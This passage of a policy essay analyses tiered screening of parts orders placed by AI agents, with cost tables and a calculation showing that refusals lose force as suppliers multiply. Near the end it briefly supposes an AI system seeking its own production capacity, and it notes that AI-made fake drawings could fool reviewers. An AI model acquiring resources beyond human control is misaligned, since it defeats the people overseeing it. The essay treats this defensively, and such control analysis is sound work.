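| 2 | The customer | Whether the order matches their request | 20% | 2 hours | $2 |
| 3 | An engineer at the supplier | What the part is for | 2% | 1 day | $20 |
| 4 | Outside specialists | Whether the whole project makes sense | 0.1% | 5 days | $400 |

The software accepts the agent's permission but flags the order because the customer has never used this supplier and threaded tubes are on a list of parts to ask about. The customer confirms the order by phone two hours later. The engineer then asks for a drawing of the finished product, sees that the tube carries a cable to a lampshade, and approves the order. The checks have taken 26 hours and cost about $22, more than half the price of the tubes.

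The average order fares much better:

0.01 + (0.2 × 2) + (0.02 × 20) + (0.001 × 400) = $1.21.

The average delay is about an hour. A supplier could spread the cost over all its customers, so nobody would pay $22 for an unlucky choice of part.

If the customer had refused to share the drawing, the order would have gone to the outside specialists, whose review would have cost ten times as much as the tubes. A supplier would probably decline such an order instead. For cheap parts, the highest tier would therefore amount to a refusal, and honest people with confidential designs would bear much of the burden. A malicious customer could have an AI model produce a convincing drawing of a lamp, so the engineer would do better to ask for evidence that is harder to invent, such as an earlier order for the lamp's circuit board.

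Whether a day's delay matters depends on the product. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) reports that short pieces of DNA can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, while gene-length pieces take about a week. An extra day would double the wait for a short piece but add only about a seventh to the wait for a gene.

Small suppliers would find the controls harder to afford. If the software and training cost $50,000 a year, a company with a million annual orders would pay five cents per order, while a workshop with 2,000 would pay $25. Critics such as David Sacks make the same complaint about AI regulation, saying it favours large companies, and the Belfer Center responds that requirements can grow with the risk. In fabrication, a workshop making only ordinary brackets might need nothing beyond tier 1, while a small shop with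 a five-axis machine could share an outside reviewer with other shops.

A company that hires an outside reviewer may prefer one who rarely says no. For audits of AI developers, the Belfer Center suggests that companies fund the system without choosing or directly paying their auditors. It cites the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. The same rule would suit suppliers that hire outside reviewers to screen their orders.

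### Why scarcity makes control easier

A simple calculation shows how much a refusal loses its effect as the number of suppliers grows. Suppose each supplier recognises and refuses a harmful order 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the buyer keeps trying. With *n* suppliers, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95ⁿ:

| Suppliers | Chance that every one refuses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
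| 6 | 74% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

About half a dozen advanced chip foundries are therefore far easier to control than thousands of machine shops, even if the shops are just as careful. Sharing warnings among suppliers narrows the gap, because a buyer refused by one supplier can no longer start over with the next. This is the best argument for a consortium in an industry with many suppliers.

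Some buyers will avoid commercial suppliers altogether. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) concedes that no screening system is likely to stop a sophisticated state or group, which could make its own DNA. Gating can still stop many would-be attackers in biology and advanced chips, because they lack the equipment, skill or time to do the fabrication themselves. It does little to control plastic parts, which anyone with an ordinary printer can make at home.

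Scarce inputs make gating easier for the same reason scarce suppliers do. Tomašev and colleagues note that algorithms and data are easy to copy, while AI systems that do research on their own need a great deal of computing power, so access to computing power is a natural place for controls. For an AI system seeking its own production capacity, access to precise machines and power connections is also a natural place for them.

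Control over a scarce input weakens if buyers find a substitute or pay a new company to make the input, and refusing to sell to them gives them a reason to try both. This control also gives the existing supplier, and the government that regulates it, power over many harmless users. For products like the lamp, which need no scarce input, the customer's own limits on the agent will usually do more good than a national licensing scheme.
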